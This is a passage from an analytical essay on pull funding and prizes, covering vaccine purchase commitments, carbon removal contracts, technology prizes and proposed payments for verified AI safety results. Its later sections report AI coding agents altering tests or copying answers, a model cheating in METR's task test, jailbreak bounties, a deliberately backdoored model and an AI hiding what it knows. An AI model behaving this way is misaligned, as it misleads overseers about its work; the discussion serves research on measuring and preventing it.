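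Most of the evidence for early 2021 supports the second view. The manufacturers Cooper and colleagues interviewed did not say that COVAX's contracts had changed their decisions on capacity. The Serum Institute was the main exception, and the contracts may also have helped Novavax and the Chinese firm Clover, which had fewer rich customers. The evaluators doubt that earlier money would have increased supply much in the first half of 2021. They suggest that COVAX could have done better by adding more push funding and help with technology transfer to its orders, in return for guaranteed access. Gavi called their report "generally balanced".

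Early money is still useful, and would have been worth most in mid-2020 as a payment for capacity. Poor countries gain most from extra capacity because they are at the back of the queue. In Athey and colleagues' example of a year-long queue, doubling capacity saves two weeks for someone who would have waited one month, and six months for the person at the end.

A buyer that has reserved a factory's output may still not receive its doses if the factory's government blocks exports. If each country has a 30% chance of doing so, a buyer that places its whole order in one country has a 30% chance of getting nothing. Splitting the order between two countries that decide independently cuts that chance to 9%, with the same expected number of doses. In a pandemic the decisions would not be independent, so the real gain is smaller. COVAX wanted to spread its orders this way but could not find a second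 supplier of comparable size in time.

### Ready money and African factories

Gavi's later programmes address both problems. In 2024 Gavi created the First Response Fund, which can spend up to $500 million on vaccines as soon as an emergency begins, without waiting for donors. Gavi first used it in September 2024, when it agreed to buy 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine about five weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. COVAX had signed its first contract about five months after the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. But the mpox vaccine already existed and had a manufacturer, so the purchase is weak evidence of how the fund would perform with a new disease.

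COVAX paid an average of $5.79 a dose in 2021. At that price, $500 million would buy about 86 million doses, less than a tenth of what COVAX planned to send to poorer countries that year. The same money would secure 333 million doses if it were used for deposits on the Serum Institute's terms of $1.50 a dose. The fund could therefore make a real difference if Gavi spends it on capacity, but much less of one if Gavi pays the full price of finished doses.

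The African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, also launched in 2024, offers manufacturers in Africa up to $1.2 billion over ten years. Like the First Response Fund's $500 million, this is a maximum, not the amount paid so far. The scheme provides pull funding, paying a firm when its vaccine passes the WHO's quality review and again for each dose the firm sells through Gavi's and UNICEF's tenders. The firm has to pay for its own factory, and it receives no per-dose payments unless it wins tenders. The subsidy can cover the extra cost of starting production in Africa, but firms still need steady orders.

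### Turning African pledges into orders

COVAX's delays increased interest in regional buying. During the pandemic, the African Union's vaccine-buying trust matched COVAX's price for the Pfizer vaccine, at an estimated $6.75 a dose. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, now runs the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism, which covers medicines as well as vaccines.

In May 2026 Africa CDC announced the results of the mechanism's first tender, which covered ten medicines for mothers and newborns in ten countries. Wariso (2026), in *What Turns Africa's Pooled Procurement Pledges Into Paid Orders?*, reports that prices were 30% to 90% below the benchmarks the countries used. Africa CDC did not publish product-by-product comparisons or delivery costs, so outsiders cannot yet check the savings.

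The tender produced framework agreements, which set terms with several suppliers but commit no one to buy. Each country has to place its own order, accept a cost estimate, and provide a deposit or an acceptable guarantee before Africa CDC starts buying. The supplier gets paid after delivery. A health agency that receives its budget every three months may not have the deposit when it is due, and one that needs foreign currency may wait longer. Many agencies also cannot commit next year's budget. In November 2026 Africa CDC invited bids from international suppliers, with a priority list of 172 products, and countries would again order individually.

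Small payment delays can have a large effect on manufacturers. Suppose ten countries each plan to order a million packs of a medicine, and a firm needs orders for at least 8 million to run a production line. If each country has a 70% chance of finding the money on time, the firm has only a 38% chance of getting enough orders. If a guarantee raises each country's chance to 90%, the firm's chance rises to 93%. This assumes the countries' problems are unrelated, but it shows why lenders matter as much as prices.

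Africa CDC has proposed a capital fund to cover the gap until countries can pay. At a conference in Addis Ababa in November 2026, the African Export-Import Bank made a conditional offer of trade finance and payment guarantees, tied to the pooled mechanism and to multi-year purchase commitments. South Africa's health minister argued the same month that such commitments would give African manufacturers dependable demand. Governments that can commit only one year's budget at a time may not be able to make multi-year commitments, so it is unclear which orders the guarantees would cover.

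## Purchase commitments and prizes outside medicine

Vaccine buyers relied on regulators and the WHO to decide whether a vaccine worked, and payments for success depended on that decision. Outside medicine, a buyer usually has no such body, so before it can promise to pay, it has to decide what counts as success and who will check.

### Frontier's carbon removal contracts

Frontier buys carbon removal for a group of companies. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently, for example by pumping it underground or spreading crushed rock that reacts with it. The payments firm Stripe started Frontier in 2022 with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, and together they pledged $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. A second round brought the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in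 new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

Frontier calls itself an AMC and took the idea from the pneumococcal scheme, but its contracts are advance purchase agreements, backed by a public pledge to sign more. It has vetted more than 500 companies and signs a separate contract, at a separate price, with each one it picks, instead of making an open offer. It has no tail price, only a right to the first offer of a supplier's later output.

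Most of the money goes into "offtakes", where Frontier pays on delivery. Frontier also makes small "prepurchases", which are push funding because it pays young companies up front. In 2025 it signed $254 million of offtakes and $10 million of prepurchases, according to its annual letter to buyers (Frontier, 2026). The totals below come mainly from Frontier's *Progress* page.

| | Total by October 2026 | Added since November 2025 |
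|---|---|---|
| Money pledged | $1.8 billion | $915 million |
| Money contracted | $679 million | $101 million |
| Tonnes contracted | 1,835,427 | 243,300 |
| Tonnes delivered | 91,837 | 63,800 |

Suppliers have delivered 5% of the tonnes they agreed to sell. At the average contract price of about $370 a tonne, the delivered tonnes are worth about $34 million, less than 2% of the money pledged.

Part of the gap exists because some deliveries are not due yet. *Oman's 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals* (Gulam, 2026) reports a contract for 20,932 tonnes, at about $560 each, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. But many suppliers also fell behind schedule or short of their contracted volumes in 2025. Frontier blames trouble scaling up equipment and delays in opening underground storage and in certification. At the past year's pace, the remaining tonnes would take about 25 years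 to deliver. Frontier is counting on new plants to speed this up, and its suppliers started building capacity for 1.4 million tonnes a year in 2025, but it warns that some tonnes may never be delivered.

Frontier's template contract for carbon removal fixes the price and volume at signing, and the buyer pays only when a certifier issues credits, which can be well after the carbon dioxide has gone into the ground (Bebbington 2024, *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template*). A supplier that delivers too little can lose the contract but owes no damages. The buyer can withdraw only for a few listed reasons, because the supplier needs a contract that a bank will lend against.

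Bebbington argues that a late tonne does the buyer little harm, which was not true of a late vaccine. The terms suit start-ups that couldn't afford a penalty for late delivery. Like Pfizer's 2020 contract, they give suppliers no bonus for delivering early.

### How Frontier checks a tonne

A health ministry may notice if a vaccine doesn't work, but a company that buys carbon removal can't see or use it, so it won't notice if the removal never happened. The market test therefore can't protect buyers of carbon removal, who have to rely on measurement.

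Isometric, one of the certifiers that Frontier accepts, counts net removal. Suppose a project stores 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 50 tonnes would have been stored anyway, building and running the site emitted 150 tonnes, and the project shifted 30 tonnes of emissions elsewhere, Isometric would start from 770 tonnes and then allow for uncertainty. The project must also show that it needed the money from carbon credits to go ahead and that no law already required it.

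When a supplier injects carbon dioxide into a well, a meter can measure the main quantity needed to calculate removal. The carbon dioxide removed by rock dust spread on a field is much harder to measure. The rock reacts with carbon dioxide dissolved in soil water, which drains away over a wide area, so the supplier has to estimate the removal from samples and models.

Frontier approves both the certifier and the method. By March 2026 it had reviewed seven certifiers and accepted four, according to Frontier's *Approved credit issuers & protocols for offtakes*. It consults outside scientists and environmental groups before accepting a method. It doesn't require a certifier for prepurchases, though outside scientists still advise on whether to accept the delivery.

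Certifiers have a conflict of interest if they earn more by issuing more credits. Isometric charges the buyer, not the supplier, a fee that doesn't depend on the number of credits, and it picks the outside auditors itself.

Frontier signed some contracts before it had a way to check the product. In December 2023 it agreed to pay Lithos, a company that spreads crushed basalt on farmland, $57.1 million for 154,240 tonnes of carbon removal (Frontier, 2023). It didn't approve a method for measuring removal on farmland until January 2025. The template requires an approved method before the supplier can deliver. The price and quantity don't change with the method, so the supplier carries the risk that the method is stricter than it expected.

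A dispute over other Lithos credits shows how much can depend on the method. In December 2025 the certifier Puro issued 2,362 credits for a Lithos project in Wisconsin and Michigan. Kukla, Chay and Maher (2026), in *Questions about Lithos' first ERW credit issuance*, found the claimed rate of 8.3 tonnes per hectare in one year surprisingly high. It exceeded about 90% of the rates in published experiments and was about three times the rate in a well-documented trial in the same region.

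They worked backwards from the claim. About 64% of the rock would have had to dissolve within a year, and each grain would have needed at least 100 times the surface area of a smooth sphere of the same size, compared with a normal factor below 10. The water draining from the soil would have had to carry at least five times as much dissolved carbon as they would expect. They couldn't repeat the original calculation because Lithos and Puro had not published enough data, and they acknowledged that the private data might explain the result. Carbon Pulse's *ERW developer defends quantification of CO2 removal* (2026) reports that the developer stood by its figure.

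Fixed deductions would magnify an error in the gross figure. The project claimed 2,991 tonnes before deducting about 630 for emissions and later losses. If the true gross figure were a third of the claim, or about 1,000 tonnes, the same deductions would leave about 370, less than a sixth of the credits issued. If the deductions shrank in proportion, about 790 would remain.

EcoEngineers, an outside auditor, had approved these credits after checking the project against Puro's 2022 method (*Puro.Earth Production Facility Validation and Output Verification*, 2025). Frontier's list includes only the 2025 version, which Frontier approved in April 2026, so these credits should not have qualified for a Frontier offtake. The dispute still matters to any buyer that relies on certificates, because an auditor can confirm that a supplier followed a method without anyone independently reproducing the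 result.

### Whether Frontier brought carbon removal sooner

Frontier points to the growth of the industry since 2022, from a dozen or so companies to hundreds, with more than 350 new corporate buyers. It was the first offtake customer for five of the seven companies it signed offtakes with in 2025, which suggests its orders mattered to them. But Microsoft made roughly 90% of all carbon removal purchases that year, according to *Reflecting on Progress*, a review by the market tracker CDR.fyi. Several governments have also passed laws that create demand. Frontier's figures have no comparison group like the one the rotavirus vaccine provided for pneumococcus, so its effect can't be separated from those of Microsoft's purchases and the new laws.

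Frontier's claim that no outside certifiers or methods for permanent removal existed in 2022 is an overstatement, since Puro's method for rock weathering dates from that year. Frontier may still have pushed certifiers to improve, because it was a large customer that refused to pay unless its requirements were met.

The 2026 money will go to about 10 to 15 companies, on contracts of eight to ten years. Frontier will favour projects in places where governments seem likely to take over the cost when the contracts end. A promise to buy the first tonnes does little for a company that expects no customers afterwards. Frontier estimates that carbon removal on a useful scale would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

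### Prizes with a finish line

A race avoids most of these measurement problems. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. It received 106 applications, and 15 vehicles qualified. The vehicle that went farthest got stuck after 7.4 miles, and DARPA paid nothing, according to its *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004).

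DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. This time 195 teams applied and 23 vehicles started. Five completed the course, four of them within the time limit, according to Communications of the ACM. Stanford University's car won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

The result of DARPA's race was hard to dispute because it was based on time. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start, so they couldn't prepare a vehicle for that road alone. DARPA used judgement earlier, when it chose who could race. Its staff scored 136 videos and made 118 site visits, and DARPA (2006) reports that the scores from both correlated with how far the vehicles later got. This selection work added to the cost of the contest beyond the prize money.

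The jump from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months is weaker evidence that a prize can buy speed than it looks. DARPA thought in 2004 that, without the race, there would have been little progress unless someone made a substantial new investment. But DARPA was judging its own contest, and the leading university teams drew on years of publicly funded robotics research. Split among the more than 1,000 people on the 43 semi-final teams, the 2005 prize would also have come to less than $2,000 each, so most of them must have had other reasons to take part.

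The races were less successful at producing what the military wanted. Congress had set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and the armed forces fell far short. DARPA (2014) plausibly credits the races with triggering major advances in driverless vehicles, but the prize paid for a demonstration, and others had to turn it into a product.

The Netflix Prize, which the film rental company launched in October 2006, offered $1 million for a system that predicted customers' ratings at least 10% more accurately than the company's own. Netflix measured accuracy against real ratings that it had kept from the contestants. Its own system had a root-mean-square error of about 0.95 stars, so the target was about 0.86.

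The Netflix Prize drew 40,000 teams from 186 countries, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). When BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the target in June 2009, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. A rival matched its score, but BellKor won because it had submitted its final entry about 20 minutes earlier, as IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports. Judges took several weeks to validate the winner, even though the target was numerical. One judge, the computer scientist Charles Elkan, had also helped to design the contest, according to UC San Diego's *Netflix Turned to Computer Science Professor for Million Dollar Competition* (2009).

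Netflix never used the winning system, as the Packt textbook *Java Data Analysis* notes. The winning entry blended a very large number of models, and Netflix later decided the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering work. Netflix did use two methods from the entry that won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007. It planned a second contest but cancelled it after researchers showed they could identify some customers from the supposedly anonymous data.

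The target was exact but left out the cost of running the system, which the buyer cared about. An AMC's market test would probably have revealed the omission.

### XPRIZE and the trouble with judges

A clearly defined goal doesn't guarantee a winner either. In 2007 the XPRIZE Foundation and Google announced a $30 million contest, with $20 million for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. More than 30 teams entered. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times, but no team had launched by the final one in March 2018, and the grand prize went unclaimed. XPRIZE had by then paid several million dollars for intermediate milestones.

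Other XPRIZE contests leave part of the decision to judges. In the $119 million XPRIZE contest to make drinking water from seawater, 143 teams qualified. Semi-finalists have to produce 100,000 litres a day for a month, and finalists a million litres a day for a year. Anyone can check those quantities, but the prize goes to the team that does this most sustainably and at the lowest total cost. The published criteria don't specify how much weight judges will give to, for example, protecting marine life compared with the size of the plant.

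Vague criteria can cause lasting anger. In one earlier XPRIZE contest, the organisers reportedly added rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the measurable standards but did not satisfy the judges, and XPRIZE paid no grand prize, which for the teams was a form of hold-up.

| Prize | Purse | Entrants | What decided it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA race, 2004 | $1 million | 106 applications | Fastest time under ten hours | No winner |
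| DARPA race, 2005 | $2 million | 195 applications | Fastest time under ten hours | Stanford won |
| Netflix Prize, 2006–09 | $1 million | 40,000 teams | Error on hidden ratings, then time of entry | Paid; Netflix never used the final system |
| Moon landing XPRIZE, 2007–18 | $30 million | More than 30 teams | First to land, move and send pictures | No grand prize |

Sponsors often claim that a prize draws in many times its own value in private money. XPRIZE says that the 26 teams competing for its first prize, $10 million for a private spacecraft, spent more than $100 million. That total includes work that several teams duplicated, and crediting all of it to the prize assumes that none of them would have spent anything otherwise. Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, spent more on the winning craft, which flew in 2004, than the prize was worth, so he evidently had motives besides the prize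 money.

The Moon contest gives a more direct reason for doubt. SpaceIL, an Israeli entrant, carried on after the deadline and crashed a lander on the Moon in 2019. It spent part of its roughly $100 million budget after the grand prize had lapsed. The contest had prompted the project, but other donors and partners kept it going.

Netflix's chief executive made a similar boast in 2009 when he said, "You're getting Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour." At exactly that rate, the $1 million prize would have bought a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. The price was a bargain for Netflix, but it is a poor measure of what the contest added to research as a whole, because most of the work went into losing entries and many of the researchers would otherwise have been doing other useful research.

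### Payments already made for AI safety work

Sponsors have also offered small prizes for AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The four contests below cost less than a tenth of the $11.7 million that Frontier agreed to pay a single supplier in 2026.

| Contest | Money offered | What earned a payment | Who judged | What the sponsor paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 a proposal | A training method that got past known objections | The sponsor, the Alignment Research Center | $274,000 for 56 of 197 proposals |
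| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Up to $100,000 | Progress on either of two open problems | A panel of safety researchers | Prizes for several partial answers |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 in total | A new test for measuring an AI risk | A panel that the Center for AI Safety chose | $50,000 each for three tests, $20,000 each for five |
| Anthropic's public safeguard test, February 2025 | $10,000 and $20,000 | Getting a protected model to answer a full set of forbidden questions | Anthropic | $55,000 to four participants |

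The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wanted a way to train an AI system to report what its internal workings represent, even when people can't check the answer. Its example was an AI that guards a diamond. A thief might fool the cameras, and the AI might register the theft internally but report only what the cameras show. Contestants proposed training methods, and the center's researchers looked for a case in which each would fail.

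No entry solved the problem, and the largest award was $20,000. The center paid for ideas that its own staff found new and promising, so outsiders could not have confirmed that the awards led to progress. It later turned to research on formal explanations of how neural networks produce their outputs.

The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for research on how to build an AI system that doesn't resist being shut down, and how to stop a system from learning the wrong goal in training. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the winners on shutdown, later published his analysis in a peer-reviewed journal and tested a proposed solution on simple agents. The work was useful, but he was already a professional researcher and might have done it without the prize.

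Engineers have made more use of the SafeBench winners. Cybench tests whether a model can carry out hacking exercises, and AgentDojo tests whether malicious text can hijack an AI agent. Government testers in the United States were using both before the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, named them winners in April 2025. The contest therefore rewarded tests that people already used, which suggests good judging but is weak evidence that the prize led to the tests' creation. Rewarding a finished test is also much easier than rewarding a safe system, because a test is software that anyone can run.

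AI companies pay bounties to people who find ways past their safeguards, and the criterion for payment can be quite exact. In 2024 Anthropic invited testers to attack a new defence and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a single approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through every level, one of them with a single general approach.

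The two results can't be compared directly, because the first version also refused many harmless requests, and Anthropic had loosened it to make it usable. But they show that an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of a strong safeguard, since the prize may have been too small, the testers too few or the time too short.

Anthropic did use this work. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards based on the same kind of defence, and it offered another bounty of up to $25,000 for ways past them. OpenAI offered $25,000 that year for a general way past the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, but required participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Secrecy is reasonable when the findings could help an attacker, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's account of what the testers found. In both cases the company that built the safeguard also decided whether someone had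 broken it.

In a more recent contest, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a model that Jane Street had deliberately altered. Delaney's *AI safety prizes*, which suggests several larger prizes, cites the contest as an example of an interpretability problem on which progress is easy to verify. The judges only had to compare each entry with the planted trigger. Someone searching an ordinary model for a hidden flaw has no known answer to compare with, and failing to find a flaw doesn't show that the model is safe.

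## Whether pull funding could buy verified AI safety results

No funder appears to have tried a large purchase commitment for AI safety, so the case for one rests on arguments and proposals, most of them from 2026. Sponsors of past AI safety prizes often paid for work that their own judges found promising. Under the new proposals, funders would pay for verified results, which an independent party has proved or reproduced against a criterion fixed in advance.

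### Why advocates want pull funding now

Advocates mainly argue that money for AI safety is growing faster than the number of people who can give it away well. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, the pledge is worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has ever given away, though some of the money will go to causes other than AI safety.

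Some existing grant programmes are much smaller. An industry fund set up in 2023 has a little over $10 million (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). A British government programme has more than $36 million and has awarded 60 grants in eight countries (GovConExec, *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development*).

Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. lukeprog, a grantmaker there, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that it would give more if it had more staff. A new recruit would direct at least $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

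That post was a recruitment notice, and readers disputed it. One reader named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million right away. Another guessed the field already had about 50 full-time grantmakers for about 1,400 workers, and doubted it needed more. Grantmakers replied that finding founders for new projects takes far more time than renewing old grants.

The shortage of grantmakers appears real but manageable. If the co-founders gave all of their $37.8 billion to AI safety over ten years, distributing the $3.8 billion a year would take 38 to 126 grantmakers, each handling $30 million to $100 million. The field would need roughly two to three and a half times as many as it has now. It could also change how they work. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 post, suggests letting strategists choose the projects, so that reviewers only have to judge whether an applicant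 can carry one out.

A stronger argument is that a funder can sometimes name the outcome it wants without knowing who could deliver it. An essay on the forum LessWrong gives the example of making it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Its author didn't know which researchers to fund, but could define the result to pay for as a given fall in the risk of theft, judged by independent forecasters. The example also shows how hard it is to write a good criterion, because a forecast of theft is still an opinion about something that may never happen.

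Delaney adds that if donors' investments grow quickly, paying a prize later could be worth more than twice as much as making a grant now. A commenter pointed out that this holds only if donors expect better returns than the people competing for the prize. Suppose a donor's $100 million will double in three years, so the donor can promise $200 million. A team that needs $100 million today has to raise it from investors, who will want $200 million back because they could have doubled their money the same way. The donor gains only if it holds an investment that others can't buy, such as shares in a private company.

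### What the proposals would buy

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closest to a true AMC. It proposes that donors publish a specification for a safety tool and top up the price until AI companies' use reaches a set dollar amount. Its examples are tools for examining a model's inner workings, systems for outside audits, and secure computing clusters. The subsidy would be open to any supplier, and each company would decide whether to buy, which provides a market test. But the post gives no specification, sum or tail price. It also cites the 700,000 lives saved by the pneumococcal vaccine and the $100 million that teams spent on the first XPRIZE, but neither figure shows what effect the promise of money had.

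The LessWrong essay proposes that experts set the prices. Contests would first collect ideas for outcomes worth buying. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, have run similar contests for about $100,000 each, and the essay argues for spending much more. Researchers would then value each outcome, perhaps by dividing play money among them, and lawyers and economists would work out which outcomes could be written into contracts. One example in the essay is a $1.2 billion payment for an automated way to trace how a model computes its answers. The essay also argues, reasonably, that a promise of billions justifies spending a few million on its design.

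However, a result's value is only the most a donor should pay. The donor needs to pay only enough for somebody capable to do the work, which may be far less. If a team would trace a model's computations for $50 million, a $1.2 billion prize would overpay by $1.15 billion. Experts in AI safety may know what a result is worth, but competing suppliers know more about what it costs to produce.

Delaney thinks prizes work when nobody can predict the winner, checking a solution is easy, and publicity helps. But teams that hope to win keep their methods and failures secret, so rivals repeat the same mistakes. A badly chosen target can also draw researchers away from more important work. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them.

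By these standards, Delaney rates AI policy and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as poor subjects for prizes with exact criteria. Nobody can yet describe a solution to alignment in enough detail to set such criteria. Delaney rates technology for checking how AI chips are used as the best subject, and suggests an AMC for a set number of devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them.

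The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has the most detailed plan. In a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, it calls for prizes led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The prizes would reward technology that lets companies or countries check whether others are keeping an agreement about how they use AI chips. A 2010 law allows private donors to fund a federal prize and a nonprofit to run it, but forbids the agency to favour donors.

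The simpler of the two kinds of contest IFP proposes would state a problem and pay whoever solves it. One problem is to tell from power and temperature readings whether a data centre is training a model, even if the operator tries to disguise it. Another is to cut the computing needed for cryptographic proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model but take far too much computing for everyday use. IFP points to ZPrize, which paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptography. Average speed improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times, and by as much as 150 times in one category. IFP doesn't estimate how much of that would have happened without the prizes.

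In the other kind, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and enter mock agreements, such as a promise not to train models. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. They would also get research budgets up front, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. IFP accepts that no contest could match an attack by a national intelligence service.

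IFP wants to combine pull funding with grants from government research agencies, because most of these technologies have no working prototype. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, similarly recommends quick grants for more basic research and AMCs only where technical milestones are clear, as they are for secure computing clusters that can train large models.

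### What an outsider could check

The possible purchases below run from the easiest for an outsider to check to the hardest.

| Purchase | How an outsider would check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Rerun the program that checks the proof | Whether the proved statement is the one that matters |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Pay attackers to break it | Attacks that nobody tried |
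| Replication of a study | Repeat the experiment from its code and data | Whether the finding holds for other models |
| Measured drop in a named failure | Run hidden tests with and without the new method | Failures that the tests miss |
| Claim that a model is safe overall | No agreed method | Almost everything |

A computer program can check every step of a formal proof, so a buyer needn't trust the proof's author. The LessWrong essay describes such proofs as the most obvious target for a prize, probably for new models built to have provable properties. The buyer still has to choose the right statement to prove, because a proof that a program never moves a robot arm beyond its limits doesn't ensure safety if the arm can hurt someone within those limits.

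A separate IFP essay describes a sealed enclosure for AI chips with an extra processor that checks and signs claims about their use. Opening the enclosure would erase its secrets and disable the chip. A developer could use the enclosure to prove how much computing a training run took, or that a model had passed a test, without handing over the model. The essay proposes about $30 million of push funding over three years to reach a mature prototype.

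Once a prototype exists, a buyer could specify a maximum price, a maximum slowdown, and the attacks the device must survive. One successful attack would show that the device had failed, but surviving an attack would be much weaker evidence that it is secure. An AMC might suit this product because the supplier would have to build a production line for devices that only a few buyers want.

The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results, including reproducing a paper's main claim. The buyer should pay the same whether or not the claim holds up, or replicators will have a reason to confirm it. Replicators also need the model used in the paper, which may be unavailable if its developer has replaced it.

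In Delaney's example, a weak AI model supervises a stronger one that researchers have deliberately made untrustworthy. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's harmful actions within a fixed computing budget. All of this can be measured, but a supervisor that catches this model's harmful actions might miss another's.

A model's overall safety is hard to verify by testing. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester would need about 300,000 uses in a row without a failure. Those uses would have to resemble real ones, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as in real use. Delaney mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a diverse panel of researchers would award once they agreed that alignment was solved. Teams would have to trust the judgement of a panel that might not exist for years, which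 is a form of hold-up.

### A sample contract

A contract could pay for a reduction in a specific failure, such as cheating by AI coding agents. An agent asked to repair a program may alter the tests that check its work, or copy an answer it was not meant to see. A donor could put a hypothetical $50 million in escrow for methods that reduce this cheating, and any team could enter.

To qualify, a method must reduce a model's rate of cheating on 2,000 hidden tasks by at least 80%. The model must still honestly complete at least 95% as many tasks as it does without the method, and its running cost may rise by at most 10%.

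| Stage | Dates | Most the fund pays | Vaccine counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a draft criterion and pay people who find faults in it | January to June 2027 | $1 million | The specification for a qualifying vaccine |
| Up to eight teams develop methods, with $250,000 each | July 2027 to June 2028 | $2 million | Grants for early trials |
| Hidden tests, with $1 million each for up to four teams that pass | July to August 2028 | $4 million | A large late-stage trial |
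| Two outside groups rebuild each method and test it on new tasks | September to November 2028 | $5 million, including the cost of writing all the tests | Review by regulators and the WHO |
| Challenge period, when anyone can earn money by showing that a method fails | December 2028 to February 2029 | $2 million | Safety monitoring after approval |
| AI developers adopt a method at some cost to themselves | March 2029 to February 2032 | $36 million | The subsidy for doses that a country chooses to buy |

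In the last stage, each developer pays the supplier $1 million a year and the fund adds $4 million. The fund would cover nine such payments, for example three developers for three years. The supplier would then have to license the method to any developer at or below the tail price of $1 million a year until 2035.

The replication stage makes it less likely that a team wins by luck. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks without the new method, so a team must cut that rate to 4%, or 80 tasks out of 2,000. A method with a true rate of 5% would pass about 2% of the time. If eight teams entered methods like that, the chance that at least one passed would be 15%. Requiring a second pass on 2,000 new tasks cuts that chance to about 0.3%.

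Most of the money depends on the market test, but $1 million a year is trivial for a large AI company, which might pay it for the publicity and never use the method. The contract should therefore require the company to run the method in its own coding product, where the extra computing is a real cost. If the donors work for an AI company, adoption by that company shouldn't count, because their own employer would be paying the money that triggers the subsidy.

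Unlike a vaccine, a method costs almost nothing to copy, so after the challenge period a developer could build its own version and pay the original team nothing. The fund would have to count this as adoption and pay the team. The developer's extra computing would serve as the market test. There could be disputes over whether one method is a copy of another.

A contract like this may not ease the shortage of grantmakers. By lukeprog's figures, one new grantmaker could give away $50 million in six to 20 months. Writing a sound criterion, building the tests and settling disputes would probably take more expert time than that. Pull funding saves labour only when the sums are much larger or when a funder can reuse the same criterion many times.

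### When the test itself is faulty

Teams will work towards whatever the test measures, and the test may be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that estimated about 30% of the tasks were broken.

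An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Some hidden tests rejected correct work because they required details the instructions never mentioned, and others passed incomplete work.

In a purchase contract, the overly strict tests would deny payment to a team that had done what the buyer asked, and the lax ones would make the buyer pay for something useless. If 30% of the sample contract's 2,000 tasks were broken, 600 tasks would be faulty, when 80 could decide whether a team passed. Some models also got around SWE-bench Pro by copying solutions from the projects' own histories, and the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI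 coding test is broken*.

Cheating can also make a score meaningless. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the longest programming tasks that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A contract tied to such a score would have to set the rule for counting cheating before anyone entered.

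The sample contract would pay people to find such faults before the criterion becomes final. According to a LessWrong discussion of *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person checked all of SWE-bench Pro, judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable and reported this to the project, but got no reply. Under the contract, that person would earn a fee and the organisers would have to reply.

The organisers could also include tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so any apparent success would be cheating. These tasks wouldn't catch a method that teaches a model to cheat more subtly on ordinary tasks, so the challenge period comes after the teams have published their methods.

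Tests also go out of date. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the sample contract tests its methods a year after fixing the criterion. The contract should therefore fix only the criterion in advance and have outsiders write new tasks for the current models just before the test. If developers had largely stopped the cheating by then, the fund would owe the teams little or nothing more. The teams would bear that risk, just as vaccine makers bore the risk of weak demand.

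### Whether checkers could get access

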